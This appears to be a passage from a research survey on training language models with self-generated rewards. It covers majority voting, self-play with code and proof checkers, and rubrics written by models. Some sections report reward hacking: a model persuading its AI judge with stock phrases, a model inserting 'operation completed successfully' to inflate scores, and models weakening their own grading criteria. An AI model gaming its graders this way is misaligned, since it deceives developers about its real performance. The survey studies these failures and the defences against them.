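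### Why errors can cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues look at the whole batch instead. Each question in a batch contributes a change to the model's parameters, and an update applies the sum of these changes. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own contribution. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

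It is a bit like a group of people pushing a stalled car. The car goes roughly straight if most of them push forwards and a few push in random directions, but it turns if those few all push to the left.

To separate the two cases, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that true answers would produce:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage, or how much of the true update is missing. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the true one. Shrinkage mostly slows learning down, but misdirection changes what the model learns. The size of the misdirection relative to the true update, $R$, is given by

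$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong majority answer. $\sigma_e$ is the typical size of the error that a wrong majority causes, and $\sigma_g$ is the typical size of a question's contribution under true rewards. $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and $\rho_g$ does the same for the true contributions.

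For example, suppose 30% of majority answers are wrong, the errors are as large as the true contributions, and $\rho_g$ is 0.008:

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection, shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.04$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

A larger batch makes unrelated errors matter less, because their sum grows more slowly than the true update, but it can't remove shared errors, which add up as fast as the true update does.

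### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

Now suppose a grader has the true answers but flips each reward at random 30% of the time. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1. Training compares each answer with its group's average, so only the gap matters, and the expected update is 0.4 times what it would be without the flips, in the same direction. In general the factor is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of flipped rewards, so the signal disappears only when the grader flips half of them.

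Wilson and colleagues compared this with flips that followed a rule. They marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows how well the direction of the expected update matched the true one, where 1 is the same direction, 0 is a right angle and −1 is the opposite direction:

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
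| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates can exceed 1 through sampling error, and the 1.04 is especially uncertain. The rule pushed the model toward shorter answers on every question. At 30%, this effect outweighed the push toward correct answers, and the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

Majority voting behaved like the random flips. In five models from the Qwen and Llama families, its expected update matched the true one within the margin of error. The models' wrong majority answers had almost nothing in common across questions.

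If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every attempt at one question, majority voting will reward that mistake, but other questions in the batch can outweigh it. A wrong rule that affects hundreds of questions is more dangerous, even if the majority on each is smaller. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, although they tested answer length, not misconceptions.

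### Where true rewards still do better

Wilson and colleagues stress that the match is local, meaning that it holds for one update at a time. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with majority votes and another copy with true answers, and compared them on MATH-500 after 20 updates:

| Measure | Gain with majority votes | Gain with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
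| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Majority voting therefore gave most of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. Larger batches did not clearly help, so the gap doesn't seem to come from individual updates pointing in the wrong direction. Over nine updates, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though much more slowly than the true signal.

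A good match at the start also doesn't guarantee good results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was one of the five models whose updates matched, but Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote training made it worse at mathematics and that the model could fit wrong labels nearly as easily as right ones.

The two explanations probably describe different stages of training. At first, a model's mistakes on different questions have little in common, so they cancel out. Once answering 0 to everything starts to win votes, the errors reinforce one another, because the model is making the same mistake on every question. This is a guess, because Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 updates and did not measure the errors during a collapse.

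### Small datasets, early stopping and fixed labels

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to train on few questions. He et al. trained models for 600 updates on subsets of the DAPO dataset. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

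Shafayat and colleagues think that with so few questions, the model soon settles on an answer to each one and stops receiving a signal. This prevents collapse but also limits what the model can learn. When they trained a model on the test questions without the answers, its majority answers became only slightly more accurate.

They got better results by training on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select without true answers by choosing the questions on which the model agreed with itself most. Training remained stable for three passes through these questions, and the model became about as accurate as one trained with true answers on the full set. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so abandoning the problems could have raised it only a little. The researchers warn that the model could still collapse with longer training.

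Another option is to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test set, so a small sample was enough. Early stopping saves the best version of the model, but the reward would still lead to collapse if training continued.

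Developers can also record the original model's majority answers and use them as fixed labels. Answering 0 to everything then earns little reward, because 0 won't match most of the labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and about as effective, even though many of the labels are wrong. But the labels become less useful as the model improves. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 updates, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model.

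Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, instead add a bonus for rare answers to the reward. They calculate that with $G$ answers per question, the weight on the bonus must exceed $1/\log(G-1)$, or about 0.37 for 16 answers. The weight must be two to three times as large if developers add the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the model's attempts, but single answers were less accurate than with majority voting alone. They also prove that encouraging all answers equally can't correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

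### True answers for a small share of questions

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how many true answers it takes to keep training stable. They rewarded a model based on its own judgment of its solutions to school mathematics problems instead of a vote. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with true answers.

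With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade its judge with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as judges, all kept fixed during training, did not prevent the collapse, so an anchor has to be hard to fool as well as fixed.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

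Having true answers for 1% of the problems is nearly enough, even though persuasion still works on the other 99%, and part of the reason may be that the reward is logarithmic. Persuading the judge to raise its probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong and lowers that probability to 0.0001, the reward falls by about 9.2, nearly a hundred times as much. A few problems with known answers can therefore have a large effect. With majority voting, a wrong answer can never lower the reward by more than 1, so developers might need true answers for a larger share of the problems.

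## Practice on self-set problems with an outside checker

True answers to even a few problems can keep self-training stable, but someone has to supply them. For some tasks, a program can judge an answer without having the solution in advance, by running code, applying the rules of chess or checking every step of a formal proof. This kind of outside checker can also act as an anchor, because training can't change it. With a checker, a model can practise on problems it writes itself.

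### What each check adds

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gives the same wrong answer 600 times. A majority vote would reward the wrong answer, but a checker picks out the one attempt that works, and training on it makes that solution more likely. Picking it out takes about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), as much as the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The checker supplies a result that the model could not reliably get alone, though not always a new fact about the world, since the model could in principle work out what a program will print.

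The checker can only confirm solutions that the model finds, so the model also needs a good way to search. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known example of combining search with an outside checker. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with only the rules to determine who had won, and became stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who is winning. A search then tries out possible continuations. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the rule for choosing which move $a$ to explore next from position $s$. It is the one with the highest value of

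$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $Q$ is the search's current estimate of the move's value, $\pi$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total number of tries across all moves, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has made 100 tries. The move with the highest probability has $\pi = 0.6$, $Q = 0.55$ and 80 tries, so it scores 0.62. Another move has $\pi = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.50$ but only 4 tries, so it scores 0.70 and the search explores it next. If that move turns out well, training raises the network's probability for it, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

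The chess models that imitated Lichess players could only remove those players' errors, while AlphaZero could discover moves that no player had shown it. AlphaZero also always had an opponent as strong as itself. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

### One role sets problems and another solves them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write and solve programming problems:

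1. The model writes a short program and an input for it, after seeing some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid if the program finishes without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The model tries to solve problems in which one part is missing.
4. Python checks the answers, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

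For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, so that the input 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 1. The model may have to predict the output, or find any input that produces it. It may also have to write the program from a few examples, and Python then tests that program on examples the model has not seen.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of a model, a Challenger that wrote mathematics questions and a Solver that answered each one ten times. They took the Solver's most common answer as the label, as in majority-vote training, and used no outside checker.

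Both methods reward the problem-setter for difficulty. In Absolute Zero, the reward for a problem is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model always or never solves it. In R-Zero, the reward for a question is $1 - 2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$ minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch, where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one.

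| Attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 in 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' rule gives the highest reward to problems that the model can barely solve, although they say it favours moderate difficulty. R-Zero's rule favours questions that split the Solver's answers evenly, because right-or-wrong rewards vary most when half the answers succeed, which gives the strongest training signal. But answers can also split evenly because a question is ambiguous. The Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agree, which removes some bad questions but not the ambiguous ones that split its answers evenly.

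### Gains and how long they lasted

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2% to 50.4%. The model practised only on code, but its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems supplied by people. Larger models gained more. On tests similar to the practice problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 updates, by which point the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

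The gain in mathematics is less surprising because the coding model started unusually low. A general model of the same size and family, with ordinary instruction training, scored 37.0%. Self-play may therefore have mostly brought out ability that other training would have too, but all these scores are for single attempts, which can't show whether it did. The practice used no problems from people beyond one trivial starting program, but the base model had learned from human text and code in pre-training.

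R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to about 49% in three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels, the share it judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. They doubt that wrong labels fully explain the decline in scores. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right.

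At its peak, R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, although mathematics tests favour a method that practises mathematics. So the case for an outside checker depends less on the size of the early gains than on how long training can continue.

### Checking the problems as well as the answers

An outside checker can reject faulty problems as well as grade answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses in a loop like Absolute Zero's. The model had to predict the output of Python programs, which it did correctly 14% of the time before training.

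| Source of rewards for both roles | Accuracy with faulty programs removed | Accuracy with them left in |
|---|---|---|
| True outputs | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, the setter wrote programs whose output could change between runs, so there was no right answer to learn. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it also learned to make them agree whether or not they were right.

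Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than the choice of reward. This holds for Python, but their control experiment shows that the reward matters a great deal when the problems can't be ambiguous. The experiment used a small invented language where every program has exactly one output. Models trained on true outputs without the filter stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while training on the model's own answers for both roles reduced accuracy to 18%. The runs also lasted at most 700 updates, so agreement rewards might still fail later, as they did after about 1,000 updates in the most stable run by He and colleagues.

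Test accuracy barely changed when the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, but it fell from 67% to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. The average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the failure.

Even with the strict filter, the model learned quickly for only 160 updates, then more slowly until about update 440 as it reused old problems, and then stagnated. By the late stages, fewer than 1% of the setter's new problems qualified for training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related difficulty in open conversation, where models talking to themselves drift into similar states whatever the original topic.

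### How a proof checker sets the training standard

In Lean, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean shows what remains to be proved, and a small core program checks the finished proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses this check as its training standard. It combines a network that suggests tactics with a search adapted from AlphaZero's.

Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. A split into parts that need three and five more tactics therefore scores $-1 - 5 = -6$, not −9. This rule encourages the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

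The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. The program that assigned these statements selected at random whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove each one. It gave priority to new statements and to those AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not others. During reinforcement learning, the network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

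For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained on the original problem and on variations written by Gemini, up to hundreds of thousands for one problem. These were simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips. With this extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%.

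At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. But each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of practice, far longer than contestants have.

A result checked in Lean can be trusted even when nobody can follow the search that produced it. This is also why the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release.

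### Whether the formal statement means what people meant

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what its author intended. For example, $a - b + b = a$ is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for natural numbers in Lean, which defines 2 − 3 as 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. A careless translation could therefore lead Lean to accept a disproof of something true.

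Such translation errors are common. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct statement 60% of the time (81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics). For the 2024 competition, experts wrote the formal statements by hand. Mistranslations matter much less in training than when someone wants the answer to a particular question, because AlphaProof can still practise by proving or disproving the wrong statement.

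Unprovable problems can waste effort. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 machine-translated problems. They kept 3,323 after another model judged that translation errors had made the rest impossible to prove.

### Whether the problem was worth solving

Bailey and colleagues found that self-play stalled even with a reliable proof checker. They rewarded a problem-setter for writing Lean problems that the solver could solve, but only with difficulty. Over a long run, the problem-setter wrote increasingly convoluted statements. More than 80% had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these statements but learned little from them that helped with the original problems.

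The remedy is to have the setter write each practice problem as a step towards a particular unsolved one, and to have a third model, the Guide, score the practice problem for relevance and clarity. The setter's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. Training does not change the Guide, and people wrote its instructions after repeatedly inspecting the generated problems for flaws.

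Aiming at unsolved problems seems to have mattered more than the Guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Aiming at unsolved problems alone gave an estimated long-run share of problems solved of 65.5%. Adding the Guide raised it to 67.1%, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. This comparison favors the small model, which trained on these same problems and made millions of attempts, while the large model had four attempts per problem. Stronger evidence comes from 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts. The guided method solved almost 10% of them, though with twice as many attempts.

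A problem can also be useful for practice without being mathematically interesting. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste, a sense of which questions and concepts are worth pursuing, as an open research question.

### When the model checks its own work

He and colleagues argue that outside checkers can support longer training because, unlike a model's confidence, they don't become less reliable as the model changes. Their own experiment tests a weaker kind of check. They trained two small models on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, and rewarded each answer according to the model's own yes-or-no verdict rather than an outside program's. They class this as an external reward because the arithmetic is easy to check.

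Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. It did much better than with a confidence reward. A base model succeeded with only one of two ways of asking for the verdict, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

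So a model's own judgement can work as a reward when checking is very easy. The experiment doesn't show that it would work on harder tasks, and in Rentschler and Roberts's study, a model learned to persuade its judge.

### Tasks without a checker

Researchers are trying to extend self-play beyond code and proofs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a setter and a solver on questions that require searching for information, using feedback from an outside search system. Such questions cover more of what people ask, but retrieved documents can be wrong in ways that a proof checker can't. Keeping self-play productive was still a research problem in October 2026, when *Questioning the Questions* addressed it for reasoning models.

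Most of what people want from a model has no outside checker. A program can test whether a contract contains a required clause, but not whether the contract is fair or whether advice to a grieving friend is kind. Even code that passes every test may be insecure or do something the user didn't want. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue because those tasks lack such a checker. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to handle them by training a judge alongside the setter and solver, using predefined pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training standard then depends on whose preferences those pairs express and how well the judge applies them to new answers.

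## Grading criteria written by AI models

When a task has no outside checker, developers can describe a good answer and have a model judge answers against that description. This relies on the generation-verification gap, because the judge has to recognise good answers that the model rarely writes. In some recent systems, a model also writes the description.

### From written principles to rubrics

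Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an influential early version. People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful response. A model answered provocative requests, then criticised and rewrote each answer using one of the principles. The developers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one in each pair that better followed a principle. The developers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Human raters still judged helpfulness, but the AI judge replaced them for harmlessness.

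A principle covers every request, while a rubric usually lists criteria for one question and assigns points to each. For a question about storing insulin, one rubric gives 10 points for the right temperature and storage time, 7 for a warning about sunlight and heat, and −10 for claiming that insulin can be frozen. An answer that gets the temperature and time right but omits the warning earns 10 of the 17 available points, or 0.59. If the answer also says that insulin can be frozen, it earns 0.

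*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict how a computer will respond to an action, such as a typed command. An AI judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The team combines the two kinds of reward at a ratio of 9 to 1 and treats the program as a fixed reference point. It also tried asking the judge whether a prediction could have come from a real computer, but training barely progressed because the judge too often rejected predictions that were nearly or exactly right.

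Researchers at Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance have had models write the grading criteria. Their experiments used small models, so the results don't show how the companies train their main products.

### How criteria change during training

Fixed criteria stop being useful once every answer meets them, because equal rewards produce no update. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, therefore let the criteria change as the model improves:

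1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the answers and the existing criteria. It proposes four sets of new criteria, aimed at differences between the answers that the existing criteria miss.
3. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are wrong, impossible to check, repetitive or trivial, or that only reward length or an irrelevant style.
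4. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that also stays fixed, decides which answers meet each remaining criterion.
5. The program takes the set whose scores agree best with those of the other sets and stores its criteria for the next time this question comes up. It deletes stored criteria that every answer satisfies, and drops the oldest when there are more than ten.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

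In the insulin example, one answer noted that a long-acting insulin keeps for up to 56 days at room temperature. The model proposed a criterion that requires storage times for each type of insulin instead of a general figure of 28 days.

The model's reward for a set of criteria is

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \text{agreement} + \text{valid share} + \text{distinguishing share} - \text{penalties}$$

The valid share is the fraction of criteria that the frozen copy accepts, and the distinguishing share reflects how many criteria some answers meet and others don't. The penalties discourage long or numerous criteria. Agreement has the same weakness as a majority vote, since all four sets come from one model and may share a mistake. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

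The reward for an answer is

$$R_{\text{answer}} = S_{\text{base}} + \tfrac12 S_{\text{stored}} + \tfrac12 S_{\text{new}} - \text{length penalty}$$

Here $S_{\text{base}}$ is the score on two to eight base criteria, which the original model wrote before training and which never change. The other two terms are the scores on the stored and newly proposed criteria. So at least half of the possible score comes from the base criteria, and the two models that check criteria and answers are fixed too.

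Guan and colleagues tested the method on medicine, writing and science. A model with 8 billion parameters scored an average of 48.3 before training, 52.9 after training on the base criteria alone and 56.3 after training with changing criteria. The best rival method, in which a separate, untrained model updated the criteria, scored 53.2. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method scored 61.1 and the best rival 59.1.

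Three annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical questions and found 5.1% invalid at the end of training, compared with 39.1% without the frozen copy. Removing the copy also lowered the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from physicians, from 45.1 to 43.1. On a Chinese medical test, the score fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

This anchor is no more capable than the model was at the start of training, and it agreed with the annotators on only 79% of criteria. It slowed the build-up of bad criteria but didn't stop it, since 1.1% of criteria were invalid after the first of four passes through the data. Longer training might therefore still go wrong, as it did in Rentschler and Roberts's study, where a model learned to persuade fixed judges.

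### Training with and without prepared criteria

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, a separate project with a nearly identical name, tied new criteria to prepared ones. Two small sets of added parameters turn one underlying model into an answer-writer and a criteria-writer. The criteria-writer earns equal credit for four things:

- separating good answers from bad ones
- covering different aspects of an answer
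- resembling the prepared criteria from HealthBench
- helping the answer-writer revise its answers so that they score higher on the prepared criteria

In the version without the tie, the researchers dropped the credit for resemblance and measured revisions by the model's own new criteria.

These scores are for a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench Hard resembles the training data, RaR-Medicine is a different medical test, and FollowBench measures how often answers follow every instruction.

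| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| The same, then fixed prepared criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| The same, then changing criteria with the tie | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| The same, then changing criteria without the tie | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The tie added only 2.6 points on the test that resembled the training data, but about 19 on each of the other two. Without the tie, the model finished well below its untrained score on those two tests, although most of that loss came from the imitation stage. The criteria written without the tie also shifted towards safety. When the researchers used them to pick the better of two responses, accuracy on safety questions rose from 29% to 54%, while on instruction-following it fell from 54% to 45%.

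The prepared criteria alone did no better on the other tests than the untied ones, so the benefit came from combining an anchor with criteria that could change. These results need repeating. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, in training and testing, so a model may score well partly because it has learned what that judge scores highly.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that uses no prepared criteria. Its only fixed standard is a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters. The model practises answering until too many groups of answers receive high and nearly equal scores, then switches to practising writing criteria. It trains on pairs of answers that the old criteria barely separated, and earns more for criteria that separate them clearly in the same order, even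 if that order was wrong. If the old criteria scored two answers 0.81 and 0.80, new criteria that give 0.84 and 0.80 earn a reward of 0.8, and criteria that reverse those scores earn −0.8.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for the next-best method, which switched between the two kinds of practice on a fixed schedule. Training on criteria from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where answers are right or wrong, so a judge's taste could not inflate the scores. But they provide little evidence about the open-ended tasks that rubrics are meant for. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with and without prepared criteria, so their results don't show how much an anchor helps, if at all.

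### Criteria that are too easy

A model that writes its own criteria can raise its score by making them easier to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write criteria before each answer and rewarded it partly for meeting them. It also gave the model a small reward for writing about ten criteria. Without that small reward, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of experts' criteria that the answers satisfied fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. The model had merged several requirements into a few vague ones. On tests with explicit instructions, removing the reward made little difference.

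A model can get better at meeting its own criteria while those criteria become worse as general standards. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the model only for meeting its own criteria, it followed instructions slightly better than when they used the training set's reference criteria (57.2 against 56.8 on average). But its criteria became less useful for judging other models' answers. A judge using them was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% using the untrained model's criteria and 74.6% using those of the model trained on the reference criteria.

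### Answers that exploit the judge

The Qwen team found that its model inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised their scores without making them more accurate. The team now passes only the prediction itself to the judge, requires an exact match when only one output is correct, and bases part of the reward on the program's checks.

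*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how a judge's liking for self-praise affects training by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. The trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 23.7, 33.3 and 31.7. A real judge's liking for self-praise is probably weaker than a bonus of 0.5, so these figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. The failure can also be hard to notice. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, the model trained on instructions with the bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

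Judges also give credit for criteria that an answer only partly meets. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its side effects, a judge may accept the dose alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked judges against a panel of three leading models. Of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, it measured the share that all three rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Guan and colleagues used.

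A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Its gains on the rubric came mostly from criteria that an answer meets by including something, and these criteria may have encouraged the model to include too much.

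Developers can look for such problems by comparing judges over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 updates with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one score rises while the other falls, a consistently generous judge can't be the explanation, because its generosity would only shift its scores by a constant amount. The method also leaves out a random selection of criteria at each update, so the model can rely less on any one loophole. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training.

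### Judges that favour their own model's style

An AI judge also tends to overrate answers from its own model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own. On HealthBench, where many criteria require judgement, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, which is more than most of the gains described above from changing criteria. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

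*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same bias in medicine by comparing how a judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. The bias persisted in seven of eight judges when the researchers removed the rubric, and judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, so they seem to favour a familiar kind of answer rather than a model's name. Rewriting the criteria is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Guan and colleagues' gains are easier to trust because they trained a Qwen model using a judge from a second family and tested it using a judge from a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

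### Whether a model's criteria can be better than people's

None of these studies shows that criteria written by a model describe a good answer better than criteria written by humans, but there is some evidence that a model can learn more from its own criteria. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, criteria that changed beat fixed, prepared ones on HealthBench Hard by 9 points with the tie and by 6 without it. A model can learn more from criteria that don't describe a good answer any better, just as exercises can prepare students for an exam better than its marking scheme does.

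Guan and colleagues compared experts' criteria with a model's more directly. When the criteria stayed fixed, the HealthBench score was 41.8 with the experts' criteria and 38.9 with the model's. When the model could add criteria, the score was 44.6 starting from the experts' criteria and 45.1 starting from the model's, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

HealthBench can't show whether a model's grading criteria are better than physicians' criteria, because it scores answers by the physicians' criteria. If a model wrote a criterion that corrected a mistake by the physicians, answers that followed it would lose points. A fair test needs a standard that comes from neither the model nor the physicians.

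In mathematics, researchers can check a model's criteria against right answers. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model write criteria for its reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. They kept a criterion only if the correlation between meeting it and reaching the right final answer was above 0.2. For example, if three of four right attempts meet a criterion and one of four wrong attempts does, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion stays. Adding these criteria to ordinary rewards for right answers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven tests by about 1.3 points. Correlation with right answers could also be used to compare a model's criteria with a teacher's, but Sheng and colleagues did not do this.

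For open-ended tasks, researchers could collect answers that the two sets of criteria rank in opposite orders and ask new experts to choose between them. The experts would see neither rubric and would have time to consult other evidence, such as a manufacturer's leaflet on how long a type of insulin keeps. Guan and colleagues came close to this with a blind comparison on 50 medical questions. Annotators preferred the answer from the team's model on 21 questions and the rival's on 14, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about three times in ten. The rival's criteria also came from a model.

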